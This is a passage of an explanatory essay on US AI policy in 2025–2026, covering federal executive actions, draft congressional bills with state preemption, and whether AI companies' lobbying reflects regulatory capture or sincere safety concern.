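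The prediction was more accurate at the federal level, but probably for a different reason. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety ended in January 2025 because Trump revoked it, not because a judge rejected an agency's reading of a law. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary framework under which developers may let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before wider release. When an administration wants few binding rules, courts have few to strike down. The end of Chevron will not be properly tested until an agency tries to regulate AI aggressively under an old law.

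Congress could avoid that problem by writing a new law, and both chambers produced drafts in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, their draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. That could block much of the AI legislation California and New York had just passed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

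In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had gone further, with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Ten days later, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wanted Congress to act immediately. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

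### Why do AI companies lobby?

Many people suspect that large AI companies ask for regulation to keep out smaller competitors, a form of regulatory capture. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that startups cannot. If the suspicion is right, warnings about catastrophe help large companies by justifying expensive rules.

Technology companies seem mostly to have wanted fewer obligations, or at least the same ones everywhere, rather than heavy regulation that would crush their rivals. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, even though the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have spared most startups. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to override pending state AI laws, and Meta, Google and IBM also pressed for national rules that would limit state regulation. Technology companies lobbied against the RAISE Act too.

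OpenAI and Anthropic eventually supported the RAISE Act. An Anthropic executive, Sarah Heck, said that the New York and California laws "should inspire Congress to build on them." This is some evidence of sincere concern, since both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that fears an accident also has a good reason to want rules for everyone, because if it takes expensive precautions alone, a less careful competitor may overtake it. But by then, supporting the RAISE Act meant accepting fairly little extra burden, because Hochul had already negotiated much smaller fines and developers had to meet similar requirements in California anyway.

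Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September 2026 lawsuit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be protecting their profits. They may also believe that the product is dangerous and that none of them can safely slow down alone. The claim is unproven, and proof of an agreement would not by itself establish the motive.

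Motives may also differ within one company. OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political groups that announced plans to campaign against Alex Bores, one of the act's two sponsors.
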